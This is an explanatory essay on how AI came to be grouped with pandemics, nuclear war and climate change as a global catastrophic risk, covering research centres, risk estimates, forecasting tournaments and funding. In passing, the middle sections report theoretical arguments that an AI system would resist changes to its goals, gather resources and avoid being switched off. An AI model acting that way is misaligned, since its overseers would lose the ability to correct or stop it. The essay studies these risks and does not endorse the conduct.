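# How grouping AI with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change shaped the framing of AI risk

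## How AI joined the list of global catastrophic risks

Global catastrophic risks are possible events or processes that could seriously harm human well-being worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and asteroid impacts. Since the early 2000s, a small set of research centres, funders and authors has added advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to the list. Much of the vocabulary of AI risk and many of its policy ideas come from that work. Others come from mathematicians and computer scientists who worried about intelligent machines decades before such lists existed, and the contributions of the two groups are easy to confuse.

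### Two definitions

A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. An *existential risk* is an extreme kind of global catastrophic risk, one that threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, distinguishes the two by whether humanity could recover. A new virus that killed 800 million people, roughly a tenth of everyone alive, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors kept their farms, universities and governments and rebuilt within two generations. A worldwide dictatorship that never ended might kill far fewer people and still count as existential, because nobody could undo it.

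Scholars disagree about how much harm counts as a global catastrophe. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field by two of its researchers, collects several definitions. One requires the death of about 10% of the world's population or comparable damage, while others require only significant harm to a large part of humanity. The narrower term, "existential risk", has a more settled meaning, which goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

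### From the bomb to a general list

The people who built the atomic bomb were the first scientists to worry seriously about global catastrophe. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) begins with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. In June 1945 some of them helped advance the Franck report, which opposed a surprise nuclear attack on Japan and predicted a costly arms race. The same circle started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago that December. Two years later the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the Doomsday Clock for its cover, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. The editor moved them to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test. A 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It led to the Pugwash Conferences, where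 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957.

These scientists focused on one hazard. Comparison between hazards came later, partly through research on the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed them by throwing dust into the stratosphere and blocking sunlight. Beard and Torres note that this work helped to spur research on "nuclear winter", which the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled in the journal *Science*. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would similarly block sunlight, causing harvests to fail and people to starve far from any explosion. A finding about one hazard had changed the estimate of another, and the multi-hazard centres would later try to make such connections deliberately.

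By the turn of the century, the list of possible catastrophes had grown. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, discussed AI alongside biological weapons, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments, and gave civilisation about even odds of surviving the next hundred years. AI's place in the book was tentative. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) recall that Rees put people who predicted runaway machine intelligence at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared their hopes to the Christian Rapture.

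Bostrom had given AI a firmer position a year earlier. Beard and Torres date the field from his 2002 paper because it treated every threat to humanity's long-term future as a single subject. He defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and he sorted these risks into four types by outcome. A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop further. A "shriek" is an advanced civilisation that turns out narrow and undesirable, and a "whimper" is one that slowly loses everything worth having.

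By this measure, world wars and great epidemics looked small to Bostrom, since humanity had survived them. A superintelligent machine, meaning one much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, did not. He imagined one that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. An argument alone could put AI on a list of things that might permanently end human prospects, whereas a list ranked by past deaths would have left it out.

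### The centres and what they listed

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with three years of initial funding from the donor James Martin. Sandberg (2024), a long-serving member of staff, warns that his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, is neither unbiased nor complete. According to him, much of the early work was on the ethics of human enhancement, and catastrophic risk was one of three interests that gradually took shape. In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risk, where AI was one of several topics. The same year, Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković edited a book of the same name, which they divided into risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts.

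The next centre came instead from the field of risk analysis. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for people who study risk of any kind, and in 2011 they founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank. Their guiding idea, which they call integrated assessment, was to study nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and the other hazards together, so that analysts can examine the total risk and the opportunities to reduce it.

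At Cambridge the order was almost reversed, with worry about AI coming before the list. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) recalls in *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021) that the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn told him that, when he felt pessimistic, he rated an accident with AI as a likelier cause of his own death than cancer or heart disease. Price introduced Tallinn to Rees, and the three founded CSER in November 2012. When the University of Cambridge announced the plan, it named biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI. Price said these were selected because human technologies had begun to threaten human existence in a way they never had before. He also thought it was dangerous that such topics sounded like science fiction, because that kept serious researchers away. In a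 case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, Cambridge later described the centre's work as addressing questions "common to all potentially catastrophic risks".

Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, with Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. FLI's list is shorter than CSER's. Its *About us* names AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology, because each could do enormous good or harm depending on how people manage it. Climate change appears there only as a problem that the technologies might help to solve. Both organizations selected for powerful things that people make, and AI fits that criterion better than an asteroid or a volcano does.

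### The chapter that outgrew its book

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, with a chapter planned on AI. Sandberg reports that the chapter soon got "out of hand". The problem of superintelligent systems, especially self-improving ones, proved deeper and wider than Bostrom had expected, and the chapter became a research project lasting several years. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts and produced its own papers. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference explicitly on AI, where it circulated an early manuscript and Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk. Sandberg dates FHI's turn towards AI to that meeting. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey joined as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

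The chapter became a book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which was published in 2014 and became a bestseller. FHI's income rose substantially afterwards, and in 2017 it launched an AI governance programme that grew into its largest team. FHI did not produce a general book on existential risk for a wide readership until 2020, when Toby Ord published *The Precipice*.

The list of catastrophic risks gave Bostrom an occasion to study AI at length and an institute, FHI, willing to let him do so for five years. He was surveying hazards when he found that AI would not fit in a chapter. His interest in AI probably did not come from the list, since in the late 1990s, before FHI existed, he had already published an estimate of when computers might have enough power for human-level AI.

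### Arguments that needed no list

The central argument of *Superintelligence* dates back even further, to 1965. That year the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human minds far behind. Good concluded that people would not need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

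The writer Vernor Vinge took up the argument in 1993 and gave the proviso more weight, warning that the human race might die out if nobody could prevent or confine the explosion. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. He first aimed to build a safe superintelligence for its benefits, and the institute only later turned from hastening advanced AI to studying its dangers. The researcher Steve Omohundro then argued that a system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running, gather resources and resist changes to that goal, because each of these helps it achieve the goal. Bostrom developed the same point under the name "instrumental convergence".

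According to Burden and colleagues, the more formal part of this work drew on decision theory and on models of AI systems as rational agents. None of it depends on a comparison with pandemics or nuclear weapons. The concern about loss of control, meaning harm from AI systems that act against their developers' or users' intentions and that nobody can stop or correct, was already well developed before the first multi-hazard centre opened, but its advocates lacked standing. Price said in 2012 that he wanted Cambridge to give these questions "prominence and academic respectability". AI was the most outlandish item on the list at the time, so it stood to gain from being grouped with more respectable subjects.

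### Telling influence from coincidence

Shared people and money are the easiest links to document. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at FHI, became CSER's founding executive director. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a post by FHI staff, records that Price approached them soon after the announcement and that joint grant applications began within months. Tallinn helped to found two of the centres. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) later paid for a CSER director, according to its grant page, *University of Cambridge*. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, supported FHI and, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, FLI. These ties show that ideas could pass easily between the centres, but not which way they went. Tallinn's case suggests that people already worried about AI funded much of the work behind the list.

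In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched a bibliographic database for documents containing the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. They grouped the documents by how many references they shared and discarded the irrelevant groups, which left ten clusters. The cluster containing the field's founding texts overlapped most with those on climate change and AI. Their explanation is that early authors such as Bostrom and Baum were already interested in AI and cited work on it in their general writings. The overlap is also consistent with the general theory of catastrophe having shaped thinking about AI, though that is a less simple explanation. The search missed technical papers on AI safety that never use either phrase, so the overlap is not evidence about researchers who ignored the list of global catastrophic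 risks.

Timing is most useful for ruling influence out. Good cannot have taken his 1965 idea from a field that began in 2002. Timing is weak evidence that influence occurred, because AI researchers who propose a safeguard some years after biologists did may have worked it out themselves or taken it from aviation or computer security. The best evidence of influence is an AI policy whose drafters name the nuclear or biological original, especially if they had worked alongside people who study it. The case for influence is weaker if AI researchers held the same view before they saw the list, if they defend it using only facts about AI, or if people with no connection to these centres reached it too.

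### Three waves

The kinds of people who studied these risks also changed. Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three overlapping waves with many members in common. The first grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and a utilitarian ethics in which more happy lives are better. AI was an obvious concern for anyone who held both views, because the technologies that might bring about the future they hoped for might also prevent it.

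The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that took shape after 2009 and looks for how to do the most good. Many of its members adopted longtermism, the view that future people matter as much as present ones and that, since there may be vastly more of them, protecting the long-run future comes first. They chose causes by how important, neglected and tractable each one was, and many settled on the control of superintelligent AI. Beard and Torres point out that few others were working on it, so an extra researcher or dollar seemed to do more good there, and that choosing AI did not necessarily mean thinking it the most likely catastrophe.

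Scholars from earth science, disaster studies and public policy made up much of the third wave. They have been less interested than earlier researchers in the far future and less inclined to trace each disaster to a single cause, and they ask what makes societies vulnerable. In work on AI, this shifted some attention from superintelligence to nearer dangers such as malicious use. Beard and Torres's scheme may favour this wave, in which they place some of Torres's own work. It still helps explain how specialists on "existential risk", who included a transhumanist philosopher in 2002, came to include a disaster lawyer by 2018.

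### The centres by 2026

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's philosophy faculty had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg blames "suffocation" by faculty bureaucracy, though he concedes that the institute had neglected university politics. FHI's AI governance team, which left in 2021 to become the independent body GovAI, has outlived the rest of the institute, which covered the whole list of risks. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 the organisation's most productive research year yet.

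CSER continued, but its director, Matthew Connelly, left to lead AI initiatives at Columbia University. In late 2024 it advertised for a replacement, initially for one year (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Director (Fixed term)*). FLI, once run by volunteers, now has more than twenty full-time staff. GCRI remains small and covers a broad range of topics. Baum (2026) lists recent work on nuclear escalation, militaries, AI-related cybersecurity incidents and the decline of American democracy, which he now regards as closely connected to catastrophic risk.

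Other organizations also list global catastrophic risks, but they don't all mean the same thing by AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Annual Report* lists nuclear risk and climate change alongside "disruptive technologies", a heading that covers both biosecurity and AI. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) includes AI as one of five risks, but covers only its use in military decision-making, not Good's ultraintelligent machine.

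### Why study hazards together, and how to test a comparison

If AI specialists can do well on their own, the case for grouping AI with other hazards has to rest on what those hazards add. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute offers two reasons. Lessons from a well-studied hazard may carry over to a newer one, and researchers who know several hazards can compare them and set priorities. Its *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* applies the first reason. It summarises a 2022 paper in which Baum, Barrett, Robert de Neufville and Gary Ackerman compared AI with four other cases. Biotechnology, like AI, is both risky and useful. Nuclear weapons also attract the great military powers. Profitable corporations helped cause global warming, and some of them played down the danger. Policymakers once laughed at the risk from asteroids but learned to take it seriously.

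From these cases Baum and colleagues drew four general lessons:

- The extreme severity of a risk may not be enough to make anyone act on it.
- People's incentives and their cultural and intellectual leanings colour how they see a risk, perhaps most strongly when its size is uncertain.
- Efforts to reduce a risk often succeed or fail according to whether the people who stand to lose from them give their support.
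- Wider social and political conditions shape both the risk and the response.

All four concern people and politics rather than any particular technology, so they transfer readily, but this also limits their use. They give a government good reason to expect resistance from AI companies and almost no help in choosing between inspections, licences and a research pause.

Deciding whether to apply another hazard's policy to AI requires a more specific comparison than general resemblance. Two hazards may both be able to kill everyone but have nothing else in common that matters for policy. A better test is to identify the policy's enabling condition, a fact about the original case without which the policy would not have worked, and then ask whether AI meets that condition or whether something else could serve the same purpose.

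One plausible reason people stopped laughing at the risk of asteroid impacts is physical evidence. The identification of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico in 1990 helped persuade scientists that global catastrophes had really happened. Another is that nobody earns a living from asteroid impacts, so a programme to look for them threatens no industry. Loss of control over AI has left no comparable evidence, and large companies profit from the technology. Engineers can partly make up for the lack of evidence by running an AI system under test conditions and watching it misbehave, which no one can do with an asteroid. But nothing similar makes up for the presence of opponents, so anyone who cites the asteroid precedent in favour of AI policy still has to explain how to win over, or overrule, the companies that would bear the cost.

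## How AI was ranked against other hazards, and where the money went

Studying hazards together also lets researchers rank them. A donor or a graduate choosing a career cannot address every hazard, and by the mid-2010s many people in this field used a similar method to decide where to direct money or people. They estimated each hazard's probability, weighted it by what the world would lose, and adjusted for how many people were already working on it and how much one more could achieve. AI often ranked first, though in some of the best-known exercises it did so only when the question was about extinction.

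### Weighing what would be lost

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes the seriousness of a risk with three variables: scope (how many people it affects, including future generations), severity (how badly it affects them) and probability. Existential risks have the greatest scope and severity, so they outrank any other risk of the same probability.

To show by how much, he borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the wars was far bigger, because Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and the survivors' descendants could live here for all that time. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on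 Earth at any one time, a billion years leaves room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, is then worth 100 million lives in expectation.

From this he derives a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as an aid to setting priorities in impersonal charity, not as an absolute principle. It differs from the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom jokes that, because no action can rule out extinction, following that rule would mean everyone should start partying.

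The arithmetic depends on contested ethics. Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs, even if present choices decide whether it occurs. People who think morality concerns only those who exist now or will exist whatever we choose reject the last assumption. They can still regard extinction as terrible, but they have no reason to rank a small chance of it above a large chance of a war that kills half the world.

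Effective altruists usually add neglectedness and tractability by writing the value of a donation as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness. A gift of $1 million adds 10% to the resources of a field that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.1% to those of a field that spends $1 billion. Other things being equal, the money does a hundred times more good in the smaller field. In the early 2010s, neglectedness strongly favoured AI safety. Tractability was much harder to judge, because nobody could say what it would cost to solve 1% of the problem of controlling a superintelligent machine.

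### The first estimates

In July 2008 FHI asked participants at its Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the median answers at three levels of harm.

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
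| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

AI ranks seventh of the eight hazards by its chance of killing a million people and joint first by its chance of killing everyone. The median estimate for natural pandemics falls more than a thousandfold from the first measure to the second, while the median for AI only halves. The respondents apparently thought that a superintelligent machine would either do little harm or kill everyone.

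Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The survey was informal, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Climate change was not on the form, and several respondents wrote it in. Molecular nanotechnology, the imagined building of machines atom by atom, tied with AI for first place in 2008 but later stopped being listed separately in the best-known rankings. That is another reason for caution, because high estimates from interested people can reflect what they have been reading.

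Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gave his own estimates for a longer list of hazards. He put the total chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at 1 in 6, counting permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. He estimated the chance at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. He gave nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage 1 in 1,000 each, a hundredth of the figure for AI, and natural pandemics 1 in 10,000.

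Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* objects that even this range seems too narrow for such a topic, and that it is unclear what "unaligned AI" covers. Ord mostly describes a system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow transfer of power to machines, without giving separate figures for them. His total for AI should be higher if the 1 in 10 estimate leaves those out, and if it includes them, he is comparing several kinds of disaster with single ones such as nuclear war.

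### Would safe AI remove the other risks?

Putting AI on the same list as other hazards also made it possible to argue that building safe AI might make the others less likely. Bostrom developed this argument in *Superintelligence* with a distinction between *state risks* and *step risks*. A state risk comes from remaining in a certain condition and grows with time. Earth is exposed to asteroids, for example, so a collision by 2040 is more likely than one by 2035. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the arrival of machines smarter than people, and its size depends mainly on how well people have prepared.

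A superintelligent system under good control might deflect asteroids, detect new viruses early and help to prevent wars. Work on the other hazards on the list offers no similar benefit, since ending the risk of asteroid impacts, for example, would not make AI safe. Money spent on safe AI therefore seems to reduce several risks at once. Some respondents to the 2008 survey already proposed crash programmes in AI and other emerging technologies, partly so that people could use them against other catastrophic risks.

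By Ord's figures, delaying AI could reduce total risk even though it prolongs exposure to other hazards. Subtracting his 1 in 10 for AI from his total of 1 in 6 leaves about 7 percentage points for all other hazards over a century, or roughly 0.7 points per decade if they are spread evenly. Suppose that safe AI would end all of those risks on arrival. A ten-year delay would then add 0.7 points of risk from other hazards, so it would reduce total risk if ten years of preparation cut the AI risk from 10% to below 9.3%. Someone who thinks AI is much safer than Ord does, or the other hazards much worse, could reach the opposite conclusion with the same calculation.

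The argument also makes the generous assumption that AI could end war and disease. A system able to do that would hold enormous power, which is what makes building it dangerous, and a system that was merely useful might help weapon designers as much as doctors. The argument is a better reason to prepare well than to hurry or to ignore the other hazards in the meantime.

### AI against nuclear war

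The most careful attempt to estimate the risk from all of these hazards was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 experts on various subjects and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions about politics and economics. They made their own forecasts, argued in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages.

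The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for long-range questions they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other forecasters will say. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

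The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar and the institute wrote up the AI forecasts, and the institute published the nuclear forecasts separately. The table below combines the median forecasts for 2100. Its "experts" are specialists in the hazard concerned, with about 30 forecasting AI risk and 13 forecasting nuclear risk.

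| | AI | Nuclear weapons | AI divided by nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 2.13% | 4% | 0.5 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5.1 |
| Experts, catastrophe | 12% | 8% | 1.5 |
| Experts, extinction | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. Experts' estimates were higher for AI at both thresholds, though by much less at the lower one. The comparison between experts' estimates is weaker because each group assessed the risk from its own subject.

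The reversal comes from forecasters' judgements about whether anyone would survive. Among superforecasters, the median extinction estimate is about 18% of the median catastrophe estimate for AI, and under 2% for nuclear weapons. These are ratios of medians, so they are only a rough guide to what any individual believed. Forecasters said a nuclear war would probably strike the Northern Hemisphere hardest and spare people on remote islands or the Arctic tundra. Some thought isolated communities would survive an AI catastrophe too, because an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI system might keep going until nobody could switch it off, or use up resources that people need to live.

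Choosing a threshold is therefore partly an ethical judgment. Suppose that a catastrophe short of extinction kills a fifth of humanity on average. If only people alive at the time count, the superforecasters' medians imply an expected loss of about 0.86% of humanity from nuclear weapons and 0.73% from AI. If such catastrophes kill less than about 14% on average, the expected loss from AI is larger. If future generations count as Bostrom proposes, almost only the extinction figures matter, and the risk from AI is five times that from nuclear weapons. The experts' forecasts rank AI first under all of these assumptions.

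The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, assign 100 new researchers, and distribute $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risk. Both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk in the survey after the tournament. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as currently underfunded but thought nuclear risk deserved more in total. Someone who thinks nuclear war is more likely than an AI catastrophe might therefore still give additional money to AI.

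### Forecasts since the tournament

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views over months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level that month. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual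 outcomes, and experts assigned 24.6%.

These errors weaken one of the main reasons the superforecasters expected little harm from advanced AI, which was doubt that it would arrive in time. But they don't prove the experts right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. Disagreement about timing also explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high.

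*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answered questions in May and June 2026 about two possible futures. In the slow one, AI is no more than a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow future and 10% in the rapid one. The typical expert attributed 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow future and about two-thirds in the rapid one. An expert's ranking of AI against other hazards may therefore depend largely on how fast they expect AI to advance.

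AI stands out less over a shorter period and at a lower death threshold. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, asked seven of its members about events that would kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. They gave war 23%, natural pandemics 22%, AI 10%, climate change 2.5% and biological weapons 2.2%. They gave another 21% to causes not on their list, which worried one member because they had tried hard to think of everything.

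### What the numbers rest on

A forecaster can start estimating the risk of a pandemic by counting past ones. Samotsvety's members listed four from the previous century that would qualify: COVID-19, HIV/AIDS and the influenzas of 1957 and 1968. Four in a hundred years is 4% a year, which makes the chance of at least one in ten years 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. The members then lowered the estimate for better medicine, raised it for air travel and public fatigue with restrictions, and ended at 22%.

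AI takeover has never happened, so its probability can't be estimated from past frequency. One member of the group instead split the question into parts, giving a 40% chance that artificial superintelligence would arrive within ten years, a 70% chance that it would lead to a million deaths if it did, and a 20% chance that AI would do so otherwise. Together these give 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. Each input is a judgement, and another member who judged differently arrived at 1%. The published 10% is an average of forecasts that ranged from 1% to 40%. The highest forecast alone would put AI at the top of the group's table, and the lowest would put it below climate change.

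The difference between AI and the other hazards is one of degree, since a historical record can support several base rates. Samotsvety first estimated a 1.5% to 5% chance that a volcanic eruption would kill a million people during the decade, then recalculated from the frequency of large eruptions and got less than 0.5%. In the 2022 tournament, some forecasters put the base rate for nuclear catastrophe at zero because no use of the bomb had killed a tenth of humanity, while others started from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One team noted that this choice could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. AI has no such record, so the loss-of-control estimate depends on theory and on tests of systems weaker than the ones people fear.

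The estimates also depend on who was asked. The people at the 2008 conference had travelled to Oxford because they took global catastrophe seriously. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of superforecasters. People who join a field because they think a certain risk is high will report high estimates of it, and surveying many of them does not make their estimates independent. Superforecasters are not a neutral standard either, because their records come mostly from short-range questions about politics and economics. They did better than experts on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, and the best scorers in both groups tended to give lower estimates of AI risk. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, which may show only that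 they know one another.

Published estimates can also influence later ones. Ord's 1 in 10 is easy to remember, and forecasters who have read it may move their own estimates towards it. If they do, their agreement with Ord is weak evidence that he was right.

The hazards also overlap. Under Samotsvety's rules, if an army used an AI-invented biological weapon in a third world war, the event counted under AI, biological weapons and world war. The rows therefore don't add up to a total, and a donor cannot read the AI row as the amount of harm that AI safety research might prevent. In the 2026 survey, experts who gave AI the largest share of risk argued that it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, while others regarded nuclear war and disease as substantial dangers in their own right. They disagree partly about which category an AI-assisted pandemic belongs in. Someone deciding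 whether to fund vaccines or computer security needs to know where in the chain of events the money would make a difference.

Some critics object to the whole exercise. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, say that research on existential risk still focuses "arguably disproportionately" on technologies such as AI and biotechnology, which many of its researchers also want to see developed. Their collection includes an essay by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who regard the field's original approach as elitist and too narrow in its methods. They want wider participation and more study of how several weaknesses in a society can combine. A table with one probability per hazard leaves out such combinations, such as a famine that becomes a catastrophe because governments have already lost the public's trust.

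In the spring before the 2022 tournament began, its designers warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

Defenders of estimating anyway argue that donors and governments set priorities whether or not anyone writes down a number. A foundation that gives nothing to AI safety because the risk "cannot be quantified" has in effect treated it as too small to matter. Bostrom compares the situation to a cave that may contain a hungry lion. The cave is unsafe to enter until somebody knows whether it does, even though nobody can calculate the odds. He adds that a precise-looking calculation of a tiny risk may be less informative than it seems, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation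 can be larger than the calculated risk.

Stated numbers also make it easier to see where people disagree. Superforecasters and AI experts both think AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but they disagree about which is more likely to cause a smaller catastrophe. Without numbers, they might simply have called each other complacent or alarmist. This is a good reason to publish estimates with their ranges and reasoning, but it doesn't justify moving millions of dollars because one hazard scored 3% and another 2%.

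### Where the money went

The ranking procedure had little to do with FHI's early funding. Sandberg reports that between 2005 and 2016 about 60% of the institute's money came from the Martin School at Oxford, 20% from private donors and 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers' use of the same catastrophe models could cause a crisis. Staff sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills.

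Funding grew after *Superintelligence*. FHI researchers received $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on uncertainty and precaution. Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given in FHI's first eleven years, though Oxford's limits on hiring left a large part of it unspent.

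A book about AI helped FHI raise money that also paid for work on disease. The institute used its new freedom to set up a biosafety team, which warned colleagues about the coronavirus in early 2020 and later worked on the response to the pandemic. This expansion into biosafety suggests that AI was not crowding out other subjects at FHI.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, had chosen its causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. From the mid-2010s, its programme on global catastrophic risks concentrated on AI and biosecurity. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Nuclear weapons never became a main area of the programme, partly because other foundations were already working on them.

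The MacArthur Foundation, the largest of those funders, was providing about 45% of philanthropic funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction when it announced in 2021 that it would wind down its grants in the field. Many specialists had to look for other careers. This was the steepest fall in funding for any of the hazards in these years, but AI did not cause it. MacArthur decided to leave after reviewing what its own nuclear programme could achieve, and did not base the decision on a comparison of nuclear risk with AI risk.

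Career advice changed more deliberately. In 2020, 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism organisation that helps people choose high-impact work, recommended seven problems to work on. AI came first, followed by biological catastrophes, nuclear security and extreme climate change. The other three were broader projects, such as improving how institutions make decisions. In March 2025 the organisation announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, which it thought might be only a few years away. It kept its older advice on other problems online but turned most of its new effort to AI, which left its advisers less time for the other hazards.

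The evidence that AI displaced work on other hazards is therefore fairly clear in career advice but weak in funding. Grants for AI grew quickly, but this does not show that other areas lost money, especially when the donors were new to the field and might never have paid for work on missile treaties. A clear case of displacement would be a donor cutting a biosecurity or nuclear budget to spend the money on AI, and neither FHI's accounts nor MacArthur's withdrawal provides one. Open Philanthropy might, however, have given more to biosecurity if nobody had persuaded it to worry about AI. Private grants are also a small part of world spending on disease and nuclear security, most of which comes from governments that have never used Bostrom's rule.

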